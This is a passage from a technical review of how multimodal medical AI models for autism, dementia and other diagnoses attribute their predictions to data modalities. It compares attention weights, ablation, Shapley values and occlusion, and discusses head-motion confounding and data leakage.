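which is the sum of the squared differences between the two. An expert can outline a breast lesion, but no one can specify the right share of connectivity in an autism diagnosis, since clinicians make the diagnosis without a scan. If developers nevertheless trained MMGL to give connectivity a score of 0.6, the score would reflect their instruction. The later layers could still rely on something else, and the chart would look more plausible than before.

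### From words and patches to four modalities

None of these experiments used a four-by-four attention matrix with a contribution score for each column. Their results show that attention weights cannot be assumed to be faithful, but their failure rates do not apply to such scores. For example, the tests by Liu and colleagues do not show that MMGL's top-ranked modality counts against the diagnosis in 28% to 40% of patients.

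Some differences favour MMGL. It does not mix the modalities before its attention step, so it resembles the simple encoder of Jain and Wallace, for which attention agreed much better with gradients. Modalities are also much coarser units than words or patches. Jin and colleagues found that heatmaps could rank four image types reasonably well even when they failed to locate the right features. Attention scores might likewise rank modalities correctly, although that study tested methods based on gradients, activations or changes to the input, not attention.

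Other differences make MMGL harder to explain. Jain and Wallace's networks had a single layer after attention, whereas MMGL has several steps. MMGL's score also averages four rows of attention, while the language experiments tested one row that led directly to the prediction. Finally, MMGL's modalities may contain overlapping information about the label, so removing one might have little effect on the prediction, whatever its score.

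Chen and Huang compared modality-level scores with Integrated Gradients, and Cai and colleagues ran their model with either imaging or non-imaging data removed. These checks tested only the overall ranking of the scores. Neither shows whether the model depends more on a modality for patients with higher scores for it.

A direct test would compare each patient's scores with the effect of changing that patient's data. Random guessing would be too weak a baseline, because with four modalities it picks the most influential one in only a quarter of patients. If connectivity were the most influential modality for 90% of patients, a chart that showed everyone the same high connectivity score would be right for 90% of them without using any information about the individual. Scores meant to explain individual diagnoses would have to do better than that fixed chart.

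## Measuring a modality's contribution by changing the input

Researchers who compare a patient's contribution scores with the effect of changing that patient's data must choose what to change and which effect to measure. They can train a new model without a modality, or keep the trained model and alter its input. They can measure accuracy over many patients or the output for one patient. These methods measure different things, so their results can disagree even when each method works as intended.

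### Removing, shuffling and masking

The usual form of ablation is to retrain the model without a modality. If $A(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the set of modalities *S*, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the full set, the loss from removing modality *m* is

$$L_m = A(\mathcal{M}) - A(\mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\})$$

*Multimodal Fusion for Fine-Grained Classification of Breast Fibroadenoma and Phyllodes Tumors* (2026) reports such a comparison for a model that distinguishes two kinds of breast tumour. Accuracy was 73.65% with images alone, 74.50% with images and clinical data, 76.78% with images and written ultrasound descriptions, and 78.06% with all three. Removing the clinical data from the full model therefore lowers accuracy by 1.28 points, and removing the descriptions lowers it by 3.56. Every version included the images, so the comparison doesn't measure their contribution. The version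 without clinical data had a higher AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases) than the full model, so which version is best depends on the measure used.

A network retrained without one modality can learn to get the same information from the others. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the modality was replaceable, but the original network may still have relied on it heavily.

Permutation keeps the trained network *f* and swaps one modality's data between patients. Let $x_{-m}$ stand for a patient's other modalities and π(*k*) for the person whose data replace those of patient *k*. The drop in accuracy over *N* patients is

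$$P_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^k)=y^k\big]-\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^k_{-m},\,x^{\pi(k)}_m)=y^k\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the predicted class matches the label $y^k$ and 0 otherwise. The perceptual score, which Gat, Schwartz and Schwing proposed in 2021, applies this idea to whole modalities. The swapped data are realistic on their own, but the combination may not be, for example when a ten-year-old's brain scan ends up with a forty-year-old's demographic record.

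Occlusion replaces the modality with a fixed reference $r_m$, such as zeros or the average over the training data, and records the change in the output:

$$\Delta_m(x) = f(x) - f(x_{-m},\, r_m)$$

Here *f* is a probability or another continuous output. The formula needs no label, so it works for a single patient. Researchers can also mask the inputs of many patients and measure the drop in performance, as in *End-To-End Prediction of Knee Osteoarthritis Progression With Multi-Modal Transformers* (2023). When its model combined X-rays with MRI, X-rays accounted for 0.04 to 0.13 of the total drop and MRI for 0.87 to 0.96, depending on how far ahead the model predicted.

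Masking a modality can affect accuracy and individual outputs very differently. Suppose masking a questionnaire changes the diagnoses of 20 patients in 100, correcting ten and making ten others wrong. Accuracy stays the same, so an accuracy-based measure puts the questionnaire's contribution at zero, even though the questionnaire affected 20 diagnoses. Conversely, a modality can raise accuracy on a dataset by ten percentage points and have no effect on a particular patient's diagnosis.

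### Shapley values over modalities

The effect of removing a modality depends on which others remain. Shapley values deal with this by averaging over all the possibilities. Let $v(S)$ be the model's accuracy or output when only the modalities in *S* are available. With *M* modalities, the Shapley value of modality *m* is

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{m\})-v(S)\big]$$

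The fraction is the probability that exactly the modalities in *S* come before *m* if one adds them all in random order. With two modalities there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big]$$

Cai and colleagues report enough figures for MM-GTUNets to allow a worked example. They ran the model on fMRI connectivity alone, on the non-imaging data (age, sex and site) alone, and on both. The baseline uses neither input and labels everyone "control".

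| Data available | Accuracy, autism | Accuracy, ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "control") | 53.73% | 62.54% |
| Non-imaging | 52.00% | 58.07% |
| Imaging | 76.49% | 79.58% |
| Both | 82.92% | 82.68% |

For autism, imaging adds 22.76 points if it comes first and 30.92 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 26.84. Non-imaging data subtract 1.73 points if they come first and add 6.43 if they come second, which averages to 2.35. The two values sum to 29.19 points, the difference between 82.92% and 53.73%. Imaging's share of that total is therefore 92%, and the share of non-imaging data is 8%.

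The same calculation for ADHD gives non-imaging data a Shapley value of −0.69 points, even though adding them to imaging raised accuracy by about three points. If we use AUC instead of accuracy, with 50 as the score for guessing, the Shapley value is about +3.4. The sign of a small contribution can therefore depend on the performance metric.

SHAPE, a method by Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), uses the model's performance as *v*, as in this example. MM-SHAP, by Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), uses the model's output. It calculates Shapley values for small parts of the input, such as words and image patches, and reports each modality's share of their total size:

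$$\text{share}_m = \frac{\sum_{j \in m}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j}|\phi_j|}$$

MM-SHAP can describe a single prediction, whether or not it is correct. However, it uses absolute Shapley values, so a modality's share does not show whether that modality supported the prediction.

### Weights and ablations in the autism models

For MM-GTUNets, imaging ranks first in both the ablation results and the learned weights. This is a weak test, because with only two items to rank, a random ranking would agree half the time.

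The comparison is less favourable within the non-imaging data. Sex had the largest average weight of the three characteristics, but among models with a single type of non-imaging data, those with age were the most accurate. Cai and colleagues describe sex's influence on the predictions as larger and age's as more consistent. Both results can be correct, because these weights concern only the population graph. Still, anyone who used the weights to decide which characteristic to collect would have chosen sex, even though age gave more accurate models.

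Chen and colleagues also trained DeepASD on each of the four ABIDE modalities separately and on combinations of them. Connectivity gave the best result of any single modality, combinations that included it did significantly better than those that did not, and adding the other three improved on connectivity alone. Connectivity also had the largest learned weight. In their second dataset, with its three brain atlases, the Dosenbach atlas was the best single imaging input. They describe this, too, as consistent with the weights.

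The attention weights and the ablations both support the conclusion that connectivity is the most useful of the four modalities for predicting the label across the dataset, but neither describes an individual. A network trained on connectivity alone is also a different network from the full model, which may use connectivity less.

Two invented patients illustrate what the averages can hide. The table gives the model's probability of autism for each patient with different data available, and the resulting Shapley values.

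| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither modality | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Connectivity only | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Demographic data only | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| **Shapley value of connectivity** | **0.33** | **0.03** |
| **Shapley value of demographic data** | **0.03** | **0.30** |

The model diagnoses both patients with autism with similar confidence, one because of connectivity and the other because of demographic data. If most patients resembled the first, connectivity would have the highest average score and the largest average effect, but a chart that ranked it first for everyone would mislead the second patient's doctor. Even shuffling the charts among patients would leave every average unchanged. Average scores can therefore agree with average effects even if each patient's chart is unrelated to that patient.

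### An occlusion measure on three medical datasets

Occlusion can provide a figure for each patient as well as for a dataset. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, developed a measure of this kind and applied it to three medical datasets. They divide modality *i* into $h_i$ parts, which are image patches, words or single table entries, and mask one part at a time. If $p_0^k$ is the model's output for patient *k* and $p_{i,l}^k$ the output with part *l* masked, the total change is

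$$d_i^k = \sum_{l=0}^{h_i-1}\big|p_0^k - p_{i,l}^k\big|$$

They average this over the patients to get $d_i$, add up its entries if the model has several outputs, and divide by the total for all *n* modalities:

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}^\top d_j}$$

The published formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose a model gives one patient a probability of 0.80. Masking four image patches in turn changes it to 0.70, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84, and masking age and sex in turn changes it to 0.75 and 0.79. The absolute changes add up to 0.18 for the image and 0.06 for the table, so the contributions are 0.75 and 0.25. The patch whose removal raised the probability to 0.84 had counted against the diagnosis, but its change of 0.04 still adds to the image's contribution.

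The first dataset pairs chest X-rays with clinical reports, and the model detects 14 classes of findings. The second pairs photographs of the retina with seven facts about the patient, such as age and diabetes status, and also has 14 classes. The third pairs tumour outlines from CT scans of the head and neck with nine clinical facts, and the model predicts the time to relapse. Gapp and colleagues combined two image encoders, a ResNet (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT), with either the language model Llama 2 or a small feed-forward network (MLP) for the non-image data. The table shows each modality's contribution on the test patients next to the performance of the combined model and of networks trained on one modality. Performance is AUC for the first two datasets and the C-index for the third.

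| Dataset and encoders | Image : other | Combined | Image alone | Other alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, ViT + Llama 2 | 0.13 : 0.87 | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Chest, ResNet + Llama 2 | 0.18 : 0.82 | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Chest, ResNet + MLP | 0.59 : 0.41 | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest, ViT + MLP | 0.02 : 0.98 | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Retina, ResNet + MLP | 0.92 : 0.08 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
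| Retina, ViT + MLP | 0.67 : 0.33 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Head and neck, ResNet + MLP | 0.65 : 0.35 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Head and neck, ViT + MLP | 0.00 : 1.00 | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

In the head and neck data, changing the image encoder reduced the images' contribution from 65% to zero, which Gapp and colleagues call a unimodal collapse. The images did contain usable information, since the ViT reached 0.678 with them alone, better than the combined model. The masks were also large enough to detect reliance on the images, because the same masks gave a contribution of 65% for the other network. The zero contribution therefore describes one trained network and does not show that images are uninformative about head and neck cancer.

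In the chest results, the text contributes so much partly because the clinical reports describe what a doctor saw on the X-ray. Gapp and colleagues removed the class names from the text, but one report still mentions a visible catheter, and the correct class for that patient is "support devices".

In an earlier version of the paper, Gapp and colleagues stated that a network trained on a single modality performs better with the modality that has the higher contribution. The journal version calls this only a potential link, and the table supports the more careful wording. The pattern holds for six of the eight models. It fails for the collapsed head and neck model and for the chest model with ResNet and MLP, which relied more on images although text alone worked far better. Both did worse than a network trained only on the modality they underused.

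The results of other explanation methods also depend on the model's architecture. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compares a model that simply joins MRI features to clinical data with one that combines them through cross-attention. The Shapley-based attributions for the same clinical data differed between the two models.

The patient with the catheter also shows that averaging hides differences between patients and between classes. The model with ViT and Llama 2 had an image contribution of 0.24 for this patient, almost twice its average of 0.13. The word "catheter" contributed most for the class "support devices", but it contributed least of all the words in the report when averaged over all 14 classes, where "no" and "acute" contributed most. A doctor who wants to know why the model chose a particular diagnosis needs to know how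 much the output for that diagnosis changed, whereas $m_i$ adds up the changes for all of them.

### Missing tests in dementia prognosis

Kamalov also restored the test results that he had hidden from his dementia model. The restored input is a real record, so this test is less artificial than masking. Restoring a hidden amyloid PET scan changed the predicted probability of dementia by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data. The range was 22% to 29% for spinal-fluid markers, 20% to 26% for MRI and 3% to 10% for genotype.

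The Shapley values of the hidden tests followed the same order, with PET highest and genotype lowest. Kamalov calls credit for an absent test "phantom attribution". Part of it may reflect information in the fact that a test is missing, and his data cannot separate this from credit for invented values. The five ways of handling missing data had similar AUCs, between 0.881 and 0.897, although the largest share of phantom attribution was about twice the smallest, so the problem cannot be detected from accuracy.

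The choice of reference can hide phantom attribution. If the model fills in a missing test with the training average, and the Shapley calculation also uses the training average to represent an absent modality, including the missing test never changes the output, so its Shapley value is exactly zero. When Kamalov instead used a sample of real participants as the reference, filling in with the training average gave 17.8% of the credit to missing tests.

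He also had four language models turn the attributions into 51,200 short reports for a memory clinic. To check the reports' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction, he restored the test's result. When the prompt named the missing tests, these statements were correct in 27% of cases for the three small open-weight models and 6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A fixed report template raised these figures to 41% and 82%. Adding a program that checked each statement against the restored result and sent errors back for revision raised them to 69% and 99.9%. The language models could not work out the answer from the attributions, which do not show how the diagnostic model would respond to a new result. For a real patient who has not had the test, a developer could only run the diagnostic model on hypothetical results.

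### Redundancy, interactions and artificial inputs

Measured contributions also have weaknesses, which are clearest when modalities overlap or are useful only in combination, as in these two invented datasets.

| | A and B overlap | A and B interact |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with A or B alone | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy with both | 80% | 90% |
| **Gain from A alone** | **30 points** | **0 points** |
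| **Loss from removing A** | **0 points** | **40 points** |
| **Shapley value of A** | **15 points** | **20 points** |

With overlapping data, modality A looks valuable alone and worthless in an ablation, and with interacting data the reverse is true. The Shapley values are similar in both cases, so they hide the difference. A developer can recover it by also reporting the interaction,

$$I_{AB} = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

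which is −30 points for the overlapping modalities and +40 for the interacting ones. For the autism results of MM-GTUNets it is about +8, so most of what the non-imaging data add to accuracy depends on the imaging data also being present.

Medical modalities often contain overlapping information. The three atlases in the second DeepASD dataset describe the same scan, so removing one leaves most of its information in the other two. In the knee study, X-rays and MRI show the same joint, so the low share for X-rays could mean that they hold little information about the disease, or that the model gets the same information from MRI.

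Masking also produces inputs that the network never saw in training, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the network has lost evidence. Gapp and colleagues reduce this risk by filling a masked image patch with the average brightness of that image and a masked number with its average over the dataset. But averages can also be unrealistic. No participant in ABIDE has the average value for sex, and a table of average connections may not resemble any real brain.

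The measured contribution also depends on the size of the mask. Masking single pixels barely affects a network's output, so small patches underestimate the image's contribution. Gapp and colleagues used 196 patches for a chest X-ray but only eight blocks for a head and neck scan, because smaller blocks would not have hidden enough of the tumour. They report that larger patches do not change the results substantially, but they know of no general rule for choosing the size. Adding up the effects of separate patches can also miss a finding that is visible in two places, since masking either one leaves the other visible.

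Despite these problems, measured contributions are less doubtful than attention weights. Every occlusion result accurately describes how the network responds to a specified input. That input may be the wrong comparison, but other researchers can check this by repeating the measurement with a different replacement.

### Models whose contributions add up by design

Developers can avoid some of these choices by building the contributions into the model. In an additive model, each modality has its own function $g_m$, and the output is a sum:

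$$\text{log-odds} = b + \sum_m g_m(x_m)$$

Each term depends on only one modality, so removing that term changes the log-odds by exactly the reported amount. *Interpretable Multimodal Learning for Cardiovascular Hemodynamics Assessment* (2024) uses a simple version, which combines two views of the heart with 15 health-record features through linear steps and a linear classifier, so the output is a weighted sum of features.

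Researchers at the University of Oxford pursue the same aim in *Quantifying contributions within multimodal fusion for clinical decisions* (2026), which concerns screening for developmental dysplasia of the hip, a condition in which the joint does not form properly. Their model combines measurements from an image with clinical data and reports how much each input, and therefore each modality, contributed to the decision. They found that it classified patients as well as or better than established ways of combining modalities. Most multimodal networks use learned, entangled features instead of measurements. Using measurements suits the hip because doctors already measure the shape of the joint, but brain connectivity in autism has no comparable short list of accepted measurements.

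An additive model cannot represent interactions between modalities. If a pattern of connectivity were typical at age ten and unusual at forty, the model would still add the same amount for it at both ages. The terms also need a convention for their zero point, because adding 1 to the connectivity term and subtracting 1 from the demographic term leaves every prediction unchanged. Developers usually make each term average zero over the training data, so that a contribution is measured relative to the average patient.

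Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, tried to keep the interactions and still have contributions that add up. CERD first fills in missing modalities from the patient's other data and mixes all the modalities through self-attention. Several classifiers, which the authors call branches, then make separate predictions. One reads all the modalities, one reads each single modality, and one reads each pair, which makes eleven branches for four modalities. The final probability of class *c* is a weighted average of the branch predictions, and CERD divides each branch's part equally among the modalities it reads:

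$$p(c) = \sum_b w_b\,p_b(c), \qquad D_m = \sum_{b\,:\,m \in b}\frac{w_b\,p_b(c)}{|b|}$$

Here $w_b$ is the weight of branch *b* and |*b*| is the number of modalities it reads. The contributions $D_m$ add up exactly to the probability, and CERD reports them as shares of that total. CERD was also more accurate than a version with only the branch that reads every modality, by 3.25 points on Alzheimer's data and 2.18 points on ADHD data.

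The division can be unfaithful even though the sum is exact. For example, if we leave out the pairs, a joint branch might have a weight of 0.5 and give the class a probability of 0.8, while the branch for modality A has 0.3 and 0.9, and the branch for modality B has 0.2 and 0.2. The final probability is 0.71, of which A receives 0.47 and B 0.24. B gets about a third of the credit although its own branch gave the class a probability of only 0.2. Half of the joint branch's contribution goes to B whether or not that branch used B. Self-attention has also already mixed the modalities, so even the MRI branch can contain information from cognitive tests.

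Wan and colleagues compared CERD's contributions with Shapley values from two other classifiers, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. All three methods ranked MRI first among four modalities on the Alzheimer's data, and behaviour and environment first on the ADHD data. Three random rankings would agree on first place in both datasets only once in 256 times. But the Shapley values describe the other two classifiers, which the researchers trained separately. The agreement is therefore good evidence that these modalities are informative about the diagnosis, but only indirect evidence about how CERD reaches its predictions.

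In a second experiment, the researchers intervened on CERD itself by hiding a modality and letting the model generate a substitute. The hidden modality's contribution fell, in the case of genetics from 27.5% to 16.8%. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model relies less on generated data, but the formula for the branch weights already assigns generated data a lower reliability. The remaining 16.8% is credited to a genetic test that the model did not have. CERD generates the substitute from the patient's other data, so the credit arguably belongs to those data.

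### A test protocol for attention-derived scores

A developer who wants to present attention-derived scores as explanations of individual diagnoses could test them as follows. The steps assume a model like MMGL, with four modalities and a set of scores for each patient.

1. **Fix the claim in advance.** Specify the trained model, the score formula and the output to explain, for example the log-odds of autism. Choose the measure of agreement and the margin that would count as success before seeing any results.
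2. **Measure the effect for each held-out patient.** Replace each modality with data from *R* other people, keep the network's weights fixed, and average the change:
$$\Delta_m(x) = f(x) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(x_{-m},\,x_m^{(r)})$$
Draw the replacements from people of similar age and from the same site where possible, so that the combinations stay realistic. Hold the patient's neighbours in the population graph constant, then repeat the measurement with a rebuilt graph.
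3. **Cover all combinations.** Four modalities have only 16 subsets, so exact Shapley values and interactions are affordable. With 20 replacements per subset, the 871 people in ABIDE would require about 280,000 runs of a small network and no retraining.
4. **Compare scores and effects patient by patient.** Check how often the modality with the highest score also has the largest effect. For each modality, check whether patients with higher scores also show larger effects. Report separately how often the top-scoring modality counted against the diagnosis.
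5. **Use demanding baselines.** The scores should predict the effects better than a fixed chart that shows everyone the average scores. They should also do better than charts shuffled among patients with the same predicted class, because scores that merely encode the diagnosis would survive that shuffling.
6. **Plant a known answer.** Retrain the model on data in which connectivity comes from randomly chosen other people, so that it carries no information about the label. First confirm by occlusion that the new model does not use connectivity. Its connectivity score should then be close to the lowest value that the formula allows in practice.
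7. **Repeat the test.** Use different replacement data and several training runs. If the measured effects themselves change with the replacement, report that uncertainty and do not count agreement with only one version as a pass.

Scores that are the same for every patient, such as DeepASD's graph weights, cannot pass the fourth step. For scores that vary between patients, passing would justify using them as a quick substitute for the measurement on similar patients and the same trained model. If they fail, the developer can instead show the doctor the effects already calculated for the test.

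## What a high score for brain imaging can mean in autism data

If MMGL's scores passed every step of this protocol, a high connectivity score would reliably mean that the model relied on the patient's connectivity data. A doctor would still not know what in those data mattered. Connectivity measurements vary with the scanner, the patient's age and how still the patient lay, as well as with anything specific to autism.

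### The claim of agreement with doctors

Zheng and colleagues regard their high connectivity scores as consistent with doctors' judgment. Doctors make that judgment without a scan, so MMGL has only the diagnosis in common with them, and its agreement with doctors is just its accuracy. It could reach that accuracy through brain differences, head movement or anything else that predicts the label in the training data.

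Correlations between connectivity and symptoms are not independent confirmation either. In *Identification of neural connectivity signatures of autism using machine learning*, the connections most useful for classification also tracked scores on an autism questionnaire. The paper notes that this is expected because the diagnosis was behavioural. The analysis also pooled autistic and non-autistic participants, and any measurement that differs between two groups will tend to correlate with questionnaire scores that also differ between them. A correlation within the autistic group alone would be stronger evidence.

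### Site, age, sex and IQ

Scanner site is a possible confounder in ABIDE because the sites recruited different proportions of autistic people. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used 884 participants from 17 sites. Of the 61 from the University of Utah, 38 were autistic, compared with 12 of the 39 from the Kennedy Krieger Institute. A network that implicitly classified scans by site from the connectivity data could use this difference, but that alone would improve its accuracy only slightly. Guessing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right for 499 people, or 56.4%, while guessing "control" for everyone would be right for 53.8%.

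Sex alone helps even less. Among the 871 people in the MMGL sample, 13% of the autistic group and 19% of the controls are female. Controls outnumber autistic participants in both sexes, so knowing a person's sex would not change the best guess about their diagnosis.

Age differs more between sites than between the autistic and control groups at a single site, but IQ can differ substantially between the groups at the same site. *MADE-for-ASD* (2024) reports that both groups at Kennedy Krieger had an average age of 10.0, but the autistic children had an average IQ of 97.9 and the controls 112.1. Connectivity patterns that reflected IQ would therefore help a model predict autism there.

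Personal characteristics can be as informative as a weak imaging model. *Using Functional or Structural Magnetic Resonance Images and Personal Characteristic Data* reports 59.2% accuracy on ABIDE with fMRI, 59.6% with personal characteristics and 65.0% with both. But simple imbalances in site, age or sex don't come close to explaining an accuracy of 80% or 90%.

### Head motion

Head motion is harder to dismiss because it directly changes the connectivity data. It lowers the measured connectivity between distant regions, according to *Individual Differences in Impulsivity Predict Head Motion during Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, which also cites studies that found more high-motion images in the scans of people with autism or ADHD. Vidya and colleagues note that researchers often report weaker long-range connectivity in autism, so the effect of movement can be mistaken for this supposed marker.

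How much autistic participants move depends on whom a study recruits. *Functional MRI connectivity of children with autism* compared autistic children with low verbal and cognitive performance, autistic children with higher performance, and typically developing children. The average head displacement between successive images was 0.31, 0.15 and 0.13 mm respectively. Confounding by motion would therefore be small in a study that recruited only the more verbal children, but could be large in one that included everyone. Movement was almost unrelated to autism severity scores (a correlation of 0.014).

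Researchers usually discard the images with the most movement, but this may not be enough. *Brain motion networks predict head motion during rest- and task-fMRI* notes that researchers almost never discard the moments that drive whole-brain connectivity, and that most studies have not checked whether movement explains the differences they report between patients and controls.

Some studies have checked whether head motion explains their findings, and the findings held up. *Atypical functional connectome hierarchy in autism* adjusted for head displacement, then repeated the analysis with the half of the autistic group that moved least and a matched set of controls. It also tested whether people with more unusual connectivity moved more. None of these checks showed a noticeable effect of motion, which is good evidence that the groups differ in connectivity for reasons other than movement. A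 classifier could still use movement, however, because training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label.

### Testing a model for confounding

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed a test for this problem. If autistic participants move more on average, even a model that ignores movement will tend to give higher autism probabilities to people who moved more. A simple correlation between movement and the model's output is therefore not proof of bias. Spisak's partial confounder test instead examines people with the same diagnosis. Its null hypothesis is

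$$\hat{y} \perp c \mid y$$

which means that the model's output $\hat{y}$ is unrelated to the confounder *c* once the recorded diagnosis *y* is known.

The test first estimates how the confounder depends on the diagnosis. It then shuffles the confounder's values among participants many times, in a way that preserves this dependence but breaks any further link with the model's output. The *p*-value is the proportion of shuffled copies in which the association between output and confounder is at least as strong as in the real data. The model does not have to be retrained.

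On ABIDE, Spisak found that site and motion were associated with diagnosis and that participants who moved more received higher predicted probabilities of autism. Bias from site remained even after ComBat, a standard statistical correction for scanner differences. The higher predictions might also reflect more pronounced autism in people who move more. The near-zero correlation between movement and severity is evidence against this explanation, but it comes from a single small sample.

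### Why one score cannot separate brain from motion

Let a patient's connectivity data *x* be the sum of a part *b* that reflects the brain and a part *m* that head motion adds. If the model is linear with weights *w*, replacing the data with those of another person, $x' = b' + m'$, changes the log-odds of autism by

$$w\cdot(x - x') = w\cdot(b - b') + w\cdot(m - m')$$

In one patient, the brain part might account for 1.8 of a total change of 2.0 and motion for 0.2, while in another these amounts could be reversed. The measured contribution of connectivity is 2.0 for both patients, and even a perfectly faithful score would be the same for both. The model receives only the sum of the two parts, so no explanation in terms of its inputs can separate the brain's contribution from that of motion.

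The developer can learn more by taking the replacement data from people who moved about as much as the patient. The motion terms should then roughly cancel, and the measured effect would fall to about 1.8 for the first patient and 0.2 for the second. The match will never be exact, because two people can move equally far in different directions or at different moments.

A high score for one of MMGL's scan-quality inputs would be a clearer warning, because it would mean the model relied on properties of the recording. Movement might really correlate with autism in some groups, and smoothness might only identify the scanner, but neither is a brain difference that a doctor could interpret. After excluding poor scans, *More than the sum of its parts* found a weak association in ABIDE between repetitive behaviour and one such quality measure, but found none between repetitive behaviour and head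 displacement. The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The model can detect movement from the connectivity data as well as from the scan-quality measures, so it may not need the quality measures. It could therefore rely heavily on motion even if the scores are high for connectivity and low for scan quality, which is the pattern one would hope to see.

### Different accuracies for the same models

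What a clinician can conclude from a score also depends on how often the model is right, and published accuracy figures differ even for the same model. Several groups have compared methods on ABIDE samples of 871 people, with the same split between autistic and control participants. *Information bottleneck-guided heterogeneous graph Learning for interpretable neurodevelopmental Disorder diagnosis* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (Rahman, Shojaee-Mend and Hatamikia, 2026) both include EV-GCN, an earlier population-graph model that also appears in the comparisons by Zheng and by Cai.

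| Source of the figure | MMGL | EV-GCN | Population graph of Parisot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 89.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | 80.3% | 81.0% | 68.4% |
| Li and colleagues | not included | 77.1% | 72.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | not included | 81.1% | not included |

MMGL is almost four points more accurate than EV-GCN in the MMGL paper, but a fraction of a point less accurate in Cai's. With 871 people, an accuracy between 80% and 90% has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so chance differences in who was sampled cannot explain why MMGL's accuracy is more than nine points lower in Cai's paper. Details of training may have contributed, along with the differences in inputs and brain atlas.

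The way researchers divide the data adds further uncertainty. *Identification of Autism spectrum disorder based on a novel feature selection method* (2022) notes that most earlier ABIDE studies relied on a single ten-fold split, whose result may depend on how people were assigned to the folds. The study repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

Accuracy varies even more across methods. *Deep Multimodal Learning for the Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes an early whole-brain analysis of ABIDE that reached roughly 60%, while Vidya and colleagues report 98.2%. Better models explain part of this increase, and leakage may explain part of it too.

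### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test participants' diagnoses reaches the model before the test. According to *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* (2018), it usually happens when researchers use the whole dataset to select informative features and only then divide it for cross-validation. The test participants' diagnoses then influence which features the model uses. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) cites an analysis that found this error in at least 15.9% of 69 ADHD classification studies.

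The effect can be large. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured it in Parkinson's disease data. In voice recordings, splitting the data by recording instead of by person raised the AUC by 0.11 to 0.20. In gene-expression data, selecting features using everyone's labels had an even larger effect. The paper also warns that explanations such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, inherit the flaws of the evaluation.

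Leakage through feature selection would favour connectivity, because MMGL has thousands of connectivity values and only a few scan-quality measures, so far more connectivity values will match the labels by chance. These chance matches could contribute to both a high score for connectivity and a good result in an ablation.

Population graphs can leak labels too. In the model of Cai and colleagues, the links between people depend partly on their diagnoses. If this calculation included the diagnoses of test participants, the graph would contain the labels the model is meant to predict. The printed formulas for rewards and penalties don't exclude test participants, but a separate term for test participants suggests that Cai and colleagues withheld these labels. The model's results also suggest this, because it reached only 52% without imaging data and should have done much better if the graph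 contained the labels.

### The Plymouth study

Vidya and colleagues at the University of Plymouth achieved the highest of these accuracies and compared explanation methods unusually thoroughly. They calculated 6,670 correlations between 116 brain regions and kept 1,000 by repeatedly training a classifier and discarding the least useful correlations. A sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, then reduced these to 100 numbers for the final classification. Accuracy rose from 91% to 98.2% when the researchers excluded participants whose average head displacement exceeded 0.2 mm.

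This rise is some evidence that motion was not the main source of the accuracy, because a model that depended on large movements should have done worse without them. But smaller movements remain in the data, and the exclusions also changed which people the model had to classify.

Vidya and colleagues compared seven explanation methods using Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test that removes the features a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. Gradient-based methods, especially Integrated Gradients, did best. The most important regions were in the visual cortex, and they remained important when the researchers processed the scans in different ways. Genetic and imaging studies had also implicated these regions, so the researchers concluded that the model had captured genuine markers of autism, not artefacts of the dataset.

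These checks support a narrower conclusion. ROAR shows that the selected features carry information about the label, but a feature that reflected head motion could also pass it. The processing methods all start from the same scans, so they can share artefacts. Agreement with earlier research makes the explanation more plausible, but Vidya and colleagues list reported differences in the frontal and temporal cortex, the amygdala, the cerebellum and several large networks, so many possible results would have matched something in that literature.

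The accuracy itself needs an explanation. Cai and colleagues also started from 116 regions and used the same kind of feature selection, but reached only 72.7% with an ordinary feed-forward network. However, *Role of Artificial Intelligence for Autism Diagnosis Using DTI and fMRI* lists a 2019 model that reached 93.6% with the same combination of feature selection and sparse autoencoder.

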